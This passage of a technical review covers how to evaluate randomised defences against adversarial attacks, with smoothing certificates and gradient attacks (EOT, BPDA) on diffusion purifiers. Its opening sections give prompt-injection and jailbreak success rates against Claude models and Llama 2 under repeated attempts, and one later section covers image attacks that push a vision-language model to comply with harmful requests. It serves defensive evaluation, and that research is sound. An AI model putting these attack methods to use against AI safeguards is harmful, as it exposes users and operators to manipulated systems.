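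The security firm Gray Swan similarly tested a later model, Claude Opus 4.5. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. A single p of 0.047 would give 38% at ten attempts and 99% at 100. A mixture in which p is 0.075 in 63% of cases and zero in the rest fits much better, giving 4.7%, 34% and 63%.

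This fit doesn't prove that the remaining 37% of cases are safe. If they had p = 0.0005 instead of zero, the rate at 100 attempts would barely change, to 65%, but at 1,000 attempts it would be 78% instead of 63%.

For each test, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios in which at least one did. Gray Swan's attack program had 200 attempts per scenario. The last column below shows how many scenarios it would have broken if every attempt had been independent, with the same success probability p. All results are for models using extended reasoning, without the additional filters Anthropic runs in its products.

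| Model and test | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken | Expected with a single p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, computer use | 2.50% | 6 of 14 | 13.9 |
| Claude Opus 5, computer use | 0.18% | 1 of 14 | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, coding | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | about 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, coding, stronger attacker | 19.47% | 36 of 40 | 40.0 |

Successes are concentrated in a few scenarios. All five successes against Opus 5 in the computer-use test came from a single scenario. The obvious explanation is that some scenarios are easier to attack, but the program also varies its attacks between attempts. If it refines an attack that works, one success in a scenario makes further success there more likely.

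With fewer attempts, the measured success rate is closer to what a single p would give. On a separate benchmark, attacks on Fable 5 succeeded 0.6% of the time with one attempt and 6.5% with 15, while a single p would give 8.6% with 15. Anthropic describes the 200-attempt tests as deliberately permissive, since a real attacker usually can't practise on the target scenario and each attempt increases the risk of detection.

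The discrepancies run in this direction because the curve 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ flattens as p rises, so an increase in p raises the success rate less when p is already high. For independent attempts, the average success rate therefore never exceeds the formula's value at the average p. The two classifiers compared earlier, each with an expected error of 10%, show how large the difference can be. Ten attempts per sample still succeed on only 10% of samples against the classifier that always makes the same errors, but on 65% against the one that misclassifies every sample with probability 0.1.

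The spread of difficulty also determines how quickly the attacker succeeds on the remaining cases. If every case has the same p, the share that survives k attempts shrinks exponentially. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the surviving share is 1/(k + 1), which is 9% after ten attempts and 1% after 100. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) discusses measurements with this slower pattern, in which the negative logarithm of the average success rate falls as a power of the number of attempts. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models the spread with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and uses it to predict the risk at larger numbers of attempts. Such a prediction depends heavily on the cases with very small p, and a short test provides the least information about those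 cases.

Retries also give the evaluator more chances to make a mistake. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, an older open model, 100 times each. With one attempt per request, none succeeded. With 100, a program that looks for refusal phrases counted all 50 requests as successful, but a language model that judged whether the answer was specific and convincing counted only 25. Some of the responses were incoherent or unrelated to the request. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of harmless responses as successes, 100 harmless responses will produce at least one false success 63% of the time.

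An evaluator who wants the success rate for k attempts should therefore calculate it for each input first and then average. If an input has e errors in m independent draws, the chance that k of those draws, picked at random, include no error is C(m − e, k)/C(m, k), which is an unbiased estimate of (1 − p)ᵏ. With two errors in 200 draws and k = 25, the estimated chance of at least one success is 23.5%. The method works only up to k = m, so 200 draws per input can't give the success rate for 1,000 attempts without an assumption about how p varies.

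## Searching for the strongest attack

The advantage measured from a set of adversarial samples is only a lower bound on what the best adversary could achieve, because a better attack would find samples with higher misclassification probabilities. The gap can be large. If an attack finds 25 samples with p(x') = 0.6, the adversary reaches τ = 0.8 with probability 0.03. If a better attack finds samples with p(x') = 0.9 for the same 25 images, that probability is 0.97. For the same reason, accuracy under one attack is an upper bound on accuracy under the best attack, apart from sampling error.

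For each starting image x, the white-box adversary wants to

maximise p(x') over all x' with d(x, x') ≤ ε.

This objective works for every threshold τ. The adversary can't try every allowed image, so it follows gradients. A gradient shows which way to change each pixel value slightly to make the classifier's output worse, and how quickly the output would worsen. Randomised defences make this search harder because the gradient changes with every random draw, and some defences include steps that have no useful gradient.

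### Averaging the gradient over many draws

If an attack follows the gradient from a single draw, it fits the image to a noise pattern that won't come up again. **Expectation over transformation** (EOT) averages the gradient over many draws instead. Let ℓ(x'; r) be the loss, a smooth measure of how wrong the classifier's output is when its randomness is r. The attack tries to increase the average loss over r, and for a smooth classifier the gradient of the average is the average of the gradients:

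∇E[ℓ(x'; r)] = E[∇ℓ(x'; r)] ≈ (1/s) Σ ∇ℓ(x'; rⱼ), summed over s draws.

With too few draws, the average is mostly noise. Suppose that, for one pixel, the true average gradient is a tenth of the standard deviation between draws. The estimated average then has the right direction 54% of the time with one draw, 67% with 20 and 98% with 400. Some of the remaining error cancels over an attack because each step uses new draws. An attack with 200 steps and 20 draws per step uses 4,000 draws in all.

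The average loss can also rank samples differently from p(x'). Suppose there are two classes and the loss is −ln of the probability that the network gives the true label, so the predicted label is wrong when the loss exceeds 0.69. One sample has a loss of 10 on 30% of draws and 0.1 on the rest. Another has a loss of 1 on every draw. The first has the higher average loss (3.07 against 1), but it is misclassified on only 30% of draws, while the second is misclassified on all of them. An attack that lowers the average probability of the true label, as the one analysed in *DiffBreak* does, would correctly select the second sample, where that average is 0.37 rather than 0.63.

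### Replacing a step that has no useful gradient

To compute a gradient, a program works backwards through the classifier and multiplies the slopes of its steps. If one slope is zero, the whole product is zero. The black-and-white version of Randomized Squeezing rounds each pixel to 0 or 1. A tiny change to a pixel almost never changes the rounded value, so the slope of this step is almost always zero.

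Averaging the gradients of individual draws doesn't fix this, since they are all zero. Yet the averaged output does change with the pixel's value. With δ = 0.2, a pixel with value v between 0.3 and 0.7 turns white with probability (v − 0.3)/0.4, which has a slope of 2.5. The noise has turned a sudden step into a gradual slope that an attacker could follow.

**Backward-pass differentiable approximation** (BPDA) gets round the problem by running the real defence on the forward pass and replacing the troublesome step with a smooth stand-in on the backward pass. The simplest stand-in is the identity, which treats the step as leaving the image unchanged and so has a slope of 1. For the pixel above, this slope has the right direction but the wrong size. For a pixel at 0.1, which always stays black, the true slope is 0, so a slope of 1 is misleading. Because the forward pass uses the real defence,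 the attacker can still check whether the changes work.

The identity is a good stand-in only for a step that changes images little. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that blurring filters and JPEG compression stay close to the identity, whereas diffusion purifiers make larger, structured changes even to unattacked images. High accuracy under BPDA is therefore weak evidence that a diffusion purifier is robust. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) measured 81.45% accuracy for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 under BPDA at an L∞ limit of 8/255. When they instead computed gradients through an approximation of the purifier, accuracy fell to 46.84%. Du and colleagues found a larger gap for a purifier built on an energy-based model, whose accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 54.90% under BPDA to 6.08% with the full gradient.

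### How Randomized Squeezing fell

The attacks that Sharad and colleagues ran in 2018 were weaker than their claim of white-box security suggests. Besides the greedy adversary, which could only choose from a pool of grey-box samples, they tried two attacks from other researchers:

- The first used ImageNet samples built with EOT to survive rotation. These samples no longer worked against the defence. However, the attack had averaged over rotations and not over the defence's own noise.
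- The second was an attack by He and colleagues designed to defeat feature squeezing. On 100 handwritten digits, it reduced the accuracy of squeezing without noise to between 0% and 1%. With noise, accuracy after 20 attack iterations was 96% for black-and-white squeezing and 70% to 74% for the two versions that smooth pixels with their neighbours.

The second result may be less impressive than it looks, because the attack was built for a deterministic defence and the paper doesn't describe averaging gradients over the noise. Sharad and colleagues noted that the EOT attack was not meant for steps without a gradient, such as rounding. BPDA was made for such steps, and Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had published it earlier that year.

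The 2020 version of the paper explains both techniques and reports a white-box test of three randomised defences, including Randomized Squeezing, on 100 ImageNet photographs. The attack defeated all three, but needed more iterations and more distortion because of the noise.

Forcing the adversary to run extra iterations protects a system less than forcing it to add distortion can, because the adversary runs the iterations once per sample, on its own computer, and can do so before it contacts the defender. Extra distortion helps only if it takes the sample past the distortion limit. Suppose the noise raises the distortion needed for an image from 2/255 to 3/255. The defence then protects that image at a limit of 2/255 but not at 4/255.

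The noise did bring gains against grey-box adversaries, and the 2018 measurements on ImageNet show where they occurred. The table gives average accuracy over nine attacks, with 100 samples per attack. The figures with noise are for δ = 0.1, and those for attacked images are averaged over 200 runs with one noise draw per image. The attacks used different distance measures and had no common distortion limit.

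| Squeezing method | Attacked, no noise | Attacked, with noise | Unaltered, no noise | Unaltered, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 bits per channel | 30.56% | 67.97% | 69.40% | 63.00% |
| 4 bits per channel | 52.11% | 67.88% | 68.00% | 61.00% |
| Non-local smoothing | 57.11% | 68.71% | 65.40% | 64.50% |
| Median smoothing, 2 × 2 | 68.11% | 66.46% | 65.40% | 57.00% |
| Median smoothing, 3 × 3 | 67.22% | 62.00% | 62.10% | 52.50% |

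Adding noise more than doubled accuracy where squeezing alone was weak, but lowered it where median smoothing already worked well. The best accuracy with noise (68.71%) was barely above the best without it (68.11%), so a defender could have achieved nearly all of the gain by choosing a better squeezing method. Accuracy was often higher on attacked images than on unaltered ones, presumably because the attacks started from photographs that the network had classified correctly.

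### Diffusion purification from 2022 to 2026

Diffusion purifiers went through a similar reversal over several years, with more disagreement about the numbers. Nie and colleagues introduced DiffPure in 2022 and reported 70.64% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, with an L∞ limit of 8/255 and one purification per image. Liu and Wei cite this figure as the start of the dispute.

Computing an exact gradient through DiffPure was difficult because it takes so much memory. DiffPure cleans an image in dozens of denoising steps, and the program normally has to store the intermediate results of all of them. Nie and colleagues saved memory with the adjoint method, which reconstructs the gradient by solving a second equation backwards. The method is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on the numerical solver.

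To attack DiffPure, Lee and Kim replaced its denoising process with a shorter one that removes the same total noise in fewer steps, so that they could compute the gradient directly. Under PGD with EOT at 8/255, DiffPure's accuracy was 74.38% with the adjoint method and 46.84% with the shorter process. AutoAttack was weaker, leaving accuracy at 63.60% even with gradients from the shorter process. The accuracy of GDMP, a purifier that uses the input image to guide the denoising, fell from 75.59% under BPDA to 24.06% under their attack.

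*ADBM* (2024) reported 45.83% accuracy for DiffPure under the same limit, using checkpointing, which stores only some intermediate results and recomputes the rest. Liu and colleagues also used exact gradients and EOT that year, but their attacks left accuracy at about 56%. Exact gradients are evidently not enough alone, and *ADBM* stresses that an attack on a randomised purifier also needs enough steps and enough draws. When tests with the same limit and scoring disagree, the lowest accuracy is the most informative, because each result is an upper bound on accuracy under the strongest attack.

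*DiffBreak* (NeurIPS 2025) reports faults in all the earlier checkpointing programs it examined. In some, rounding made the program run the denoiser at slightly different diffusion times on the forward and backward passes. Others left out part of the gradient for guided purifiers, which use the input both as the image to be cleaned and as the guide. These programs computed the gradient only through the image to be cleaned.

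MimicDiffusion shows how much a missing gradient can matter. This purifier starts from pure noise and uses the input only as a guide, so an attack that leaves the guidance out of its gradient calculation has almost no gradient to follow. The original evaluation reported 92.67% accuracy on CIFAR-10. With the missing gradient restored, accuracy was 25.78% at 8/255, under a majority vote over 128 purifications.

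For DiffPure, the new gradients made less difference than the scoring rule did. The figures below are for CIFAR-10 at an L∞ limit of 8/255, and the last two use a larger classifier network than the original test did.

| Test | Gradient | Scoring rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Adjoint method | One purification | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | Shorter denoising process | One purification, mean of five runs | 46.84% |
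| *DiffBreak* | Full | One purification | 48.05% |
| *DiffBreak* | Full | Majority vote over ten | 39.45% |
| *DiffBreak* | Full | Correct on all ten | 17.19% |

With one purification per image, the 2025 figure is no lower than the 2023 one. The difference is well within the sampling error for 256 images, though the 2025 attack took only 10 steps, against 200 in 2023. The 17.19% comes from a much harsher rule. The attack tests ten purifications at each of up to 100 steps and stops at the first wrong label, giving each image up to 1,000 chances to fail. The figure therefore describes an adversary with many retries and is of little use for estimating p(x'). The vote is a better guide to the strength of the attack, because one unlucky draw can't decide the result.

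Researchers also disagree about whether EOT is the right way to attack a purifier. In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue that averaging over all purifications gives the attack conflicting directions, so they concentrate on the vulnerable ones. *DiffBreak* tested this idea with its own gradients at 8/255, scoring by a vote over ten purifications. Against DiffPure, the selective attack left 38.28% accuracy and the ordinary one 39.45%, a difference of three images. Against GDMP, the selective attack did worse, leaving 25.39% compared with 16.80%. Averaging may produce conflicting directions, but selecting purifications has not reliably made the attack stronger.

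### Changing many pixels together

DiffPure kept some accuracy under a vote against the L∞ attack, even when the attack used good gradients. *DiffBreak* therefore introduces an attack with a different limit on changes. Ordinary attacks change each pixel separately, which produces fine-grained patterns that the purifier's noise can hide. The new attack changes neighbouring pixels together, and these smooth, low-frequency changes are harder for the noise to hide. It keeps the LPIPS distance between the original and altered images below 0.05. LPIPS measures how different two images look, based on the internal responses of a neural network.

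Under this limit, DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was at most 3.13% with a vote over 128 purifications. On ImageNet, with a vote over eight, neither DiffPure nor GDMP exceeded 0.39%, or one image in 256. These results aren't comparable with those at 8/255, because the attack may change individual pixels by more than that. They matter if a person would overlook the changes. Earlier studies support the 0.05 threshold, but it doesn't guarantee that the changes will go unnoticed in every image.

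In *TARO*, Wesego and Rooshenas (2026) used the low-frequency attack to test several purifiers on CIFAR-10, with 64 images, three trials and 20 draws per gradient. DiffPure and a one-step purifier both scored 0.0%, which agrees with *DiffBreak*. Two purifiers that repeatedly adjust the image to fit a diffusion model scored far higher, with 85.41% for AAOpt, an earlier method, and 90.10% for a version of TARO that adopts part of AAOpt.

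The second figure is only about 2.5 points below the accuracy that Wesego and Rooshenas report for the same purifier on unattacked images, so the attack hardly worked. The purifier may be much stronger than DiffPure, or the search may have failed, as it did in the original test of MimicDiffusion. Their other tests give some support to both explanations. Plain TARO had 88.27% accuracy at 8/255 when the attack approximated the purifier's gradient with a single step, but 71.09% on 128 images under AutoAttack with gradients through the whole process. The version that includes part of AAOpt showed no such drop, with 86.91% in the first test and 87.50% in the second. Until other groups have attacked it, 90.10% is best read as an upper bound that stronger attacks may lower.

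Ordinary noise has worked no better in newer settings. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, tested defences for an AI agent that looks at a web page and picks one of five products. The attacker could alter one product photo by up to 64/255, a visible change. They scored each defence on 60 pages, using new draws combined by a fixed rule. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 16/255, the agent's accuracy was 39.6% against an attacker unaware of the noise and 12.1% against one who attacked through it. Against the same two kinds of attacker, accuracy fell from 87.5% to 57.5% with a diffusion purifier, and from 89.2% to 80.8% with a version that used stronger noise. Lin and colleagues treat the purifier results as upper bounds. Their attack averaged only two draws per step, so a more thorough search might well lower these accuracies.

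### Checks on the strength of an attack

An evaluator can't prove that a search has found the best sample, but several checks can expose a search that is failing. The first is to fix the randomness, tell the attacker what it is, and run the attack again. This removes the unpredictability and leaves the gradient problems. The best attack must do at least as well here as against fresh randomness, because it can choose a different x' for each r:

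max E[wrong(x'; r)] ≤ E[max wrong(x'; r)],

where wrong(x'; r) is 1 if the label is wrong and 0 otherwise, and each maximum is over the allowed x'. If the measured success rate is clearly lower with known randomness than with fresh randomness, the attack is missing samples that exist.

DiffPure behaves as expected in this test. Liu and Wei cite a result by Liu and colleagues in which its accuracy fell to 16.8% when the attacker knew the noise, compared with about 46% under EOT attacks at 8/255. Liu and Wei attribute the gap to poor gradients that EOT can't repair, but some of it may be real protection, since there may be no single image that fools the classifier on most draws. The test shows that the gradients work for individual draws, but not how much of the gap each cause explains.

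Fixing the randomness also doesn't validate a stand-in gradient. *PurSAMERE* (2026) reports 69.08% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 against 20 steps of BPDA, with the purifier's seed fixed for both the defence and the attack. Randomness can't explain that accuracy, but a poor stand-in gradient in BPDA could, so the evaluator would still need an attack that uses the purifier's real gradient.

The next check is to increase the number of draws per gradient, for example from 10 to 20 to 40, until the results on a fixed set of images stop changing. Lin and colleagues used two draws, Lee and Kim used 20, and *DiffBreak* used up to 128. The same check applies to the number of steps. Lin and colleagues extended their attack from 60 to 180 iterations to see whether it had converged. A stable result can still be wrong, because more draws make the average gradient more precise but don't stop the search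 from settling on a poor sample.

The evaluator can also test the attack by raising the distortion limit ε. Every image allowed at a small ε is also allowed at a larger one, so the best attack can't become weaker. If accuracy rises with ε by more than sampling error, the search missed a stronger attack at the larger ε. At a very large ε, the attacker can replace every photograph with the same grey rectangle, so accuracy should fall to the level of guessing or below. If the classifier still does well, the attack program is broken.

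After the search, the evaluator should score the chosen samples on new draws. This matters even more when several attacks are tried on each image, because taking the lowest accuracy from the search draws favours the luckiest attack.

An attack can pass all these checks and still miss changes outside the set it searched. An evaluator who searched only within an L∞ limit of 8/255 could have converged on DiffPure's 39.45% under a vote and learned nothing about smooth changes to the same images.

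## Bounds that follow from the noise distribution

Running an attack gives only a lower bound on how well an adversary can do. An upper bound must also cover attacks that nobody has written yet. When a defence adds noise to its input, the noise distribution can provide such a bound. If x' is close to x, noisy copies of the two images have nearly the same distribution. The network receives only a noisy copy, so p(x') cannot be much larger than p(x). This holds for any network and for an adversary with unlimited computing power, unlike the bounds that rest on a secret key.

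### Total variation and the risk gap

The total variation distance V between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. For the cat photograph x and an altered version x', take the event that the network gives a noisy image any label except "cat". Its probability is p(x) for noisy copies of x and p(x') for noisy copies of x', so

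p(x') ≤ p(x) + V.

Clipping, squeezing or any other processing after the noise step cannot increase V, because it adds no information about which image the noisy copy came from. This is the data-processing inequality. A defender can therefore calculate V for the noise alone and then apply any network to the noisy image.

Pinot and colleagues extend the inequality from one image to a whole distribution. Their risk is the expected error on natural inputs, and their adversarial risk is the same average after the adversary has replaced each input with the worst x' within the distortion limit ε. If V is at most v for every pair of inputs within that limit, then

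adversarial risk ≤ risk + v.

The proof applies the first inequality to each input and takes the average. It assumes that x' keeps the true label of x and that the adversary chooses x' before the classifier draws its noise. The natural inputs come from a fixed distribution, so this adversary, unlike the one in EV-CSA, cannot pick the photographs that are easiest to attack. On CIFAR-10, Pinot and colleagues report over 82% accuracy on unaltered images and a guaranteed accuracy of 45% at an L2 limit of 0.5.

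For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel, V depends only on the Euclidean distance d between x and x':

V = 2Φ(d/2σ) − 1,

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. At d = σ/2, V is 0.197. An image with p(x) = 0.02 therefore gets a cap of 0.217 on p(x'). Most of that cap comes from V, and an image that the classifier never gets wrong would still have a cap of 0.197.

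Pinot and colleagues also prove a bound that multiplies the error instead of adding to it. It replaces V with the Rényi divergence, a family of measures of how much two distributions differ. The best member of that family lowers the cap in this example to 0.071.

### The exact bound for Gaussian noise

The best possible cap comes from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result about statistical tests. Among all sets of outcomes with a given probability under one distribution, the lemma gives the set with the highest probability under a second distribution. This set consists of the outcomes for which the second density is largest relative to the first. Here the outcomes are noisy images, and the set contains those that the network mislabels.

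1. For Gaussian noise, the ratio of the density around x' to the density around x depends only on how far the noisy image lies from x in the direction of x'. The further it lies in that direction, the higher the ratio.
2. The worst possible network therefore mislabels every noisy image beyond some distance c in that direction, and no others.
3. For noisy copies of x, the position along this line is a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. It exceeds c with probability p(x) when c = −σΦ⁻¹(p(x)).
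4. For noisy copies of x', the mean moves to d, so the position exceeds c with probability Φ((d − c)/σ).

Substituting c gives

p(x') ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p(x)) + d/σ).

For p(x) = 0.02 and d = σ/2, this is Φ(−2.05 + 0.5), or about 0.06.

| | d = σ/4 | d = σ/2 | d = σ | d = 2σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap if p(x) = 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1.8% | 13.8% |
| Cap if p(x) = 0.02 | 3.6% | 6.0% | 14.6% | 47.9% |
| Cap if p(x) = 0.1 | 15.1% | 21.7% | 38.9% | 76.4% |
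| Total variation V | 9.9% | 19.7% | 38.3% | 68.3% |

Cohen and colleagues used this argument to prove their guarantee for randomised smoothing. They also showed that nobody can improve it without knowing more about the network, because the worst network in step 2 can exist. It is a linear classifier whose boundary is a plane at right angles to the adversary's change. A real network may do much better than the cap.

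For a targeted attack, the same formula applies to the probability of the target label alone. If the classifier labels the unaltered cat image "lorry" on 0.1% of draws, the adversary can raise that to at most 0.5% at d = σ/2.

### From one attempt to the whole game

In the game, the adversary can choose each attempt in the light of everything that came before. If the classifier draws fresh noise every time, this doesn't help it beat the cap, because earlier results carry no information about the next draw. Whatever has happened so far, the next attempt succeeds with probability at most

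c = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p(x)) + ε/σ).

The number of successes is therefore at most the number of heads in a series of independent coin tosses, one per attempt. We can decide each attempt and its coin toss with the same new random number U, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The adversary succeeds if U is below its actual probability of success, and the coin lands heads if U is below the cap. Since the actual probability never exceeds the cap, the coin lands heads whenever the adversary succeeds.

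The caps differ if the starting images have different values of p(x). An adversary who may use each image only once can do no better than to choose the N images with the highest caps, so putting those N caps into the recursion for the Poisson-binomial distribution gives an upper bound on the advantage at any threshold τ.

Suppose all 25 starting images have p(x) = 0.02 and the adversary can move each by σ/2. The table compares the resulting bounds with the probability that an adversary who alters nothing succeeds.

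| Successes needed out of 25 | No alteration | Gaussian cap (0.060) | Total-variation cap (0.217) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 79% | 99.8% |
| 2 | 9% | 45% | 98% |
| 5 | 0.01% | 1.5% | 66% |
| 25 | 3 × 10⁻⁴³ | 3 × 10⁻³¹ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ |

The Gaussian bound practically rules out success on all 25 images, but it still allows a 79% chance of at least one success. Even a cap as small as 0.06 is therefore weak protection for a system in which a single error is enough to cause harm. Part of the 79% comes from the classifier's ordinary mistakes, which produce at least one error 40% of the time without any attack.

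The argument fails if the classifier reuses the same noise, because each result then reveals something about the noise in the next attempt. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, also assume fresh noise when the attacker is fully informed. They note that the defender then doesn't have to keep a seed secret permanently.

### Uniform noise and the running example

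Randomized Squeezing adds uniform noise, so a pixel with value v becomes a random value between v − δ and v + δ. If the adversary shifts the pixel by s, the old and new ranges share a fraction 1 − s/(2δ) of their width. For δ = 0.5 and a shift of 0.1, that fraction is 0.9. The noise is independent in each pixel, so for a handwritten digit with 784 pixels, all shifted by 0.1, the two distributions overlap by

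0.9⁷⁸⁴ ≈ 10⁻³⁶.

V then equals 1 to 35 decimal places, so the bound gives only p(x') ≤ 1. The Neyman–Pearson lemma gives the same bound, p(x) + V, because two uniform densities are equal where they overlap and the worst network mislabels every noisy image that could have come from x' but not from x.

A simpler version of the bound shows that uniform noise protects against changes with a small L1 distance, which is the sum of the sizes of the changes to all the pixels. Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness*, restate a theorem of Lee and colleagues that p changes by at most the L1 distance divided by 2δ. At δ = 0.5, shifting one pixel by 0.1 can therefore raise p by at most 0.1. Shifting all 784 pixels by 0.1 gives a bound of 78.4, which doesn't constrain p because a probability cannot exceed 1.

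Gaussian noise gives a much lower cap than uniform noise when small changes are spread over many pixels. Uniform noise with δ = 0.5 has a standard deviation of 0.289. If p(x) is 0.02 and the adversary changes all 784 pixels by one brightness step, 1/255, the cap is 0.97 with uniform noise and 0.047 with Gaussian noise of the same standard deviation. But Gaussian noise doesn't give a useful cap for the larger shift of 0.1 either, because the original and shifted noise distributions then overlap by only about one part in a million.

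Squeezing the noisy image discards information, so it could in principle bring the two distributions closer. With black-and-white squeezing and δ = 0.5, a pixel at 0 never turns white, while one raised to 0.1 turns white with probability 0.1. For an all-black image, the chance that no pixel turns white after the shift is again 0.9⁷⁸⁴, so squeezing does not bring the distributions closer. Even for a uniformly grey image with every pixel raised from 0.45 to 0.55, V is about 0.995.

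An empty bound doesn't prove that a successful attack exists. The worst-case network would have to react to any pixel value outside the range the original image could produce, and nobody trains networks to do that. The evidence against Randomized Squeezing is the white-box attack that Sharad and colleagues reported in 2020. The calculation shows only that the noise distribution doesn't guarantee any limit on an attack's success.

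### Smoothing certificates and their confidence level

If the system takes a majority vote over many noisy copies, it is enough to keep p(x') below one half. The Gaussian cap reaches one half at the distance

R = σΦ⁻¹(1 − p(x)),

so no change smaller than R can alter the outcome of a vote over all possible noise. For p(x) = 0.02, R is about 2.05σ. A smoothing certificate is a statement that the vote is constant within such a radius. It protects a classifier that uses a single draw much less, because p(x') can be close to 50% near the edge of the radius.

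p(x) is not known exactly, so a certificate uses a confidence limit. Cohen and colleagues use 100 draws to identify the most common label and 100,000 more to compute a lower limit on its probability. Their program substitutes this limit for 1 − p(x) in the formula for R, and issues no certificate if the limit is one half or less. The limit is too high with probability at most α, which they set to 0.001.

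This failure probability adds to the advantage. If an evaluator certifies N images in advance, at least one of the N limits is wrong with probability at most Nα. Otherwise the noise bound holds, so

advantage ≤ noise bound + Nα.

If the values p(x) = 0.02 in the 25-image example were upper confidence limits with α = 0.001, the bound for at least one success would rise from 0.79 to about 0.81. If the adversary can choose its 25 images from 10,000 certified ones, all 10,000 limits have to hold, and the term added to the bound becomes 10,000 × 0.001 = 10. The evaluator would then need a much smaller α, such as 10⁻⁶, which reduces the term to 0.01 and lowers the largest radius that 100,000 draws can certify only from 3.81σ to 3.64σ.

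If the certificate for an image is false, an adversary who finds the flaw can exploit it on every attempt.

The deployed program can also fail because it estimates the vote from a finite number of draws for each query. Cohen and colleagues' prediction procedure abstains when the vote is close and returns a label other than the true winner with probability at most α. This risk applies to every query, so at α = 0.001 the chance of at least one such error is at most 2.5% over 25 queries and at most 63% over 1,000.

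An adversary can also try to make the program abstain. Cohen and colleagues warn that a change slightly smaller than R can bring the vote close to a tie, so that the program often abstains. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, it abstained 12% of the time with 100 draws and 1% with 10,000.

Certificates also require a network that works well under noise. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports that certified accuracy falls sharply if the network was trained only on clean images. This would be a further obstacle for Randomized Squeezing, which adds noise to the input of an existing network. Cohen and colleagues trained with noise and certified 49% of ImageNet photographs as correct and robust at an L2 distance of 0.5. At a distance of 3.0, the share was 12%, and the noise required cut accuracy on unaltered photographs to 44%.

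### How many draws a certificate needs

Even if every draw gives the same label, n draws cannot certify a radius larger than σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)). At α = 0.001, this limit is 1.50σ for 100 draws, 2.46σ for 1,000, 3.20σ for 10,000 and 3.81σ for 100,000, so each tenfold increase in draws raises it by less than the one before. Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet photograph.

Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, estimate how much of the average radius survives with fewer draws. If the most common label usually has a probability above 0.7, n draws give a fraction of about

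1 − 1.64z/√n

of the radius that unlimited draws would give. At α = 0.001, z is 3.29, so the fraction is 46% for 100 draws, 83% for 1,000 and 95% for 10,000.

The formula was tested on LLaVA 1.6, a model that answers questions about images. An attacker alters the image to make the model comply with a harmful request, and a second language model labels each answer harmful or harmless, so the vote is between two labels. With 100 draws, the average certified radius was about half of that with 10,000 draws, close to the prediction. On four graphics cards, 100 draws took 2.8 seconds and 1,000 took 38 seconds. The certificate covers changes to the image but not to the text, and the proof assumes that the second model is as likely to label a harmful answer harmless as to label a harmless answer harmful.

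Other work makes better use of each draw. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) shows that the usual Clopper–Pearson limits are wider than necessary and replaces them with an optimal randomised version. It also uses confidence sequences, which remain valid if sampling stops as soon as there is enough evidence. *RRISE* (2026) lists further methods, such as using fewer draws for easy images and reusing results from related classifiers. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) narrows the intervals when several labels compete, but still uses 10,000 draws per image.

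Levine and Feizi count the votes exactly instead of sampling them. Their method splits the range of pixel values at a random point and replaces each pixel's value with the midpoint of the part that contains it, rather than adding noise. All the pixels can share one splitting point, and an image file has few distinct brightness levels, so a program can try every possible point. The certificate therefore has no failure probability. Like the certificate from uniform noise, it limits the L1 distance, so it is no better against a shift in every pixel.

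Zargarbashi and colleagues go furthest in reducing computation, but weaken the guarantee to do so. They replace the certificate with a quick check, which approves an image if the network is confident enough about a single noisy copy. To set the confidence threshold, they run the full certificate on 200 to 500 unlabelled images. They then choose the lowest threshold at which the check rarely approves images that the full certificate rejects.

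The Gaussian bound determines how rare this must be on unattacked calibration images. If at most 5% of future images may pass the check even though an attack has changed their label, the permitted rate for σ = 0.5 and a distance of 0.14 is Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − 0.28), or 2.7%. On ImageNet, the check approved 56.11% of photographs, compared with 70.06% for the full certificate, and the measured rate of false approvals was 2.29%. The number of network runs per image fell from 2,000 to 51, of which 50 were used to choose the label.

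The method works less well at larger distances. At 0.5, the check approved 29.01% of photographs, while the full certificate approved 54.65%. At 0.75, the permitted rate is below 0.1%, and 500 calibration images are too few to establish a rate that low. The paper gives no result for the check at that distance on the same network.

Zargarbashi and colleagues assume that the adversary has no control over which images arrive, because the 5% is an average over future images. In EV-CSA the adversary does choose the images. Out of 10,000 images, 500 could be false approvals, and an adversary who needs only 25 could submit 25 of them. The check that needs less computation therefore suits a system that monitors ordinary traffic better than one that faces an adversary who can choose the starting images.

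### What a certificate leaves out

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certificates may provide more "security theater" than security. One of their objections is that a certificate covers only the kind of distance it is stated in. An L2 certificate guarantees little against an L∞ attack, which can make a small change to every pixel. For the cat photograph, an L∞ limit of 4/255 allows an L2 distance of up to 6.1, twice the largest distance in the ImageNet results above. Rotating or shifting a photograph can change it by a much larger L2 distance while leaving it easily recognisable.

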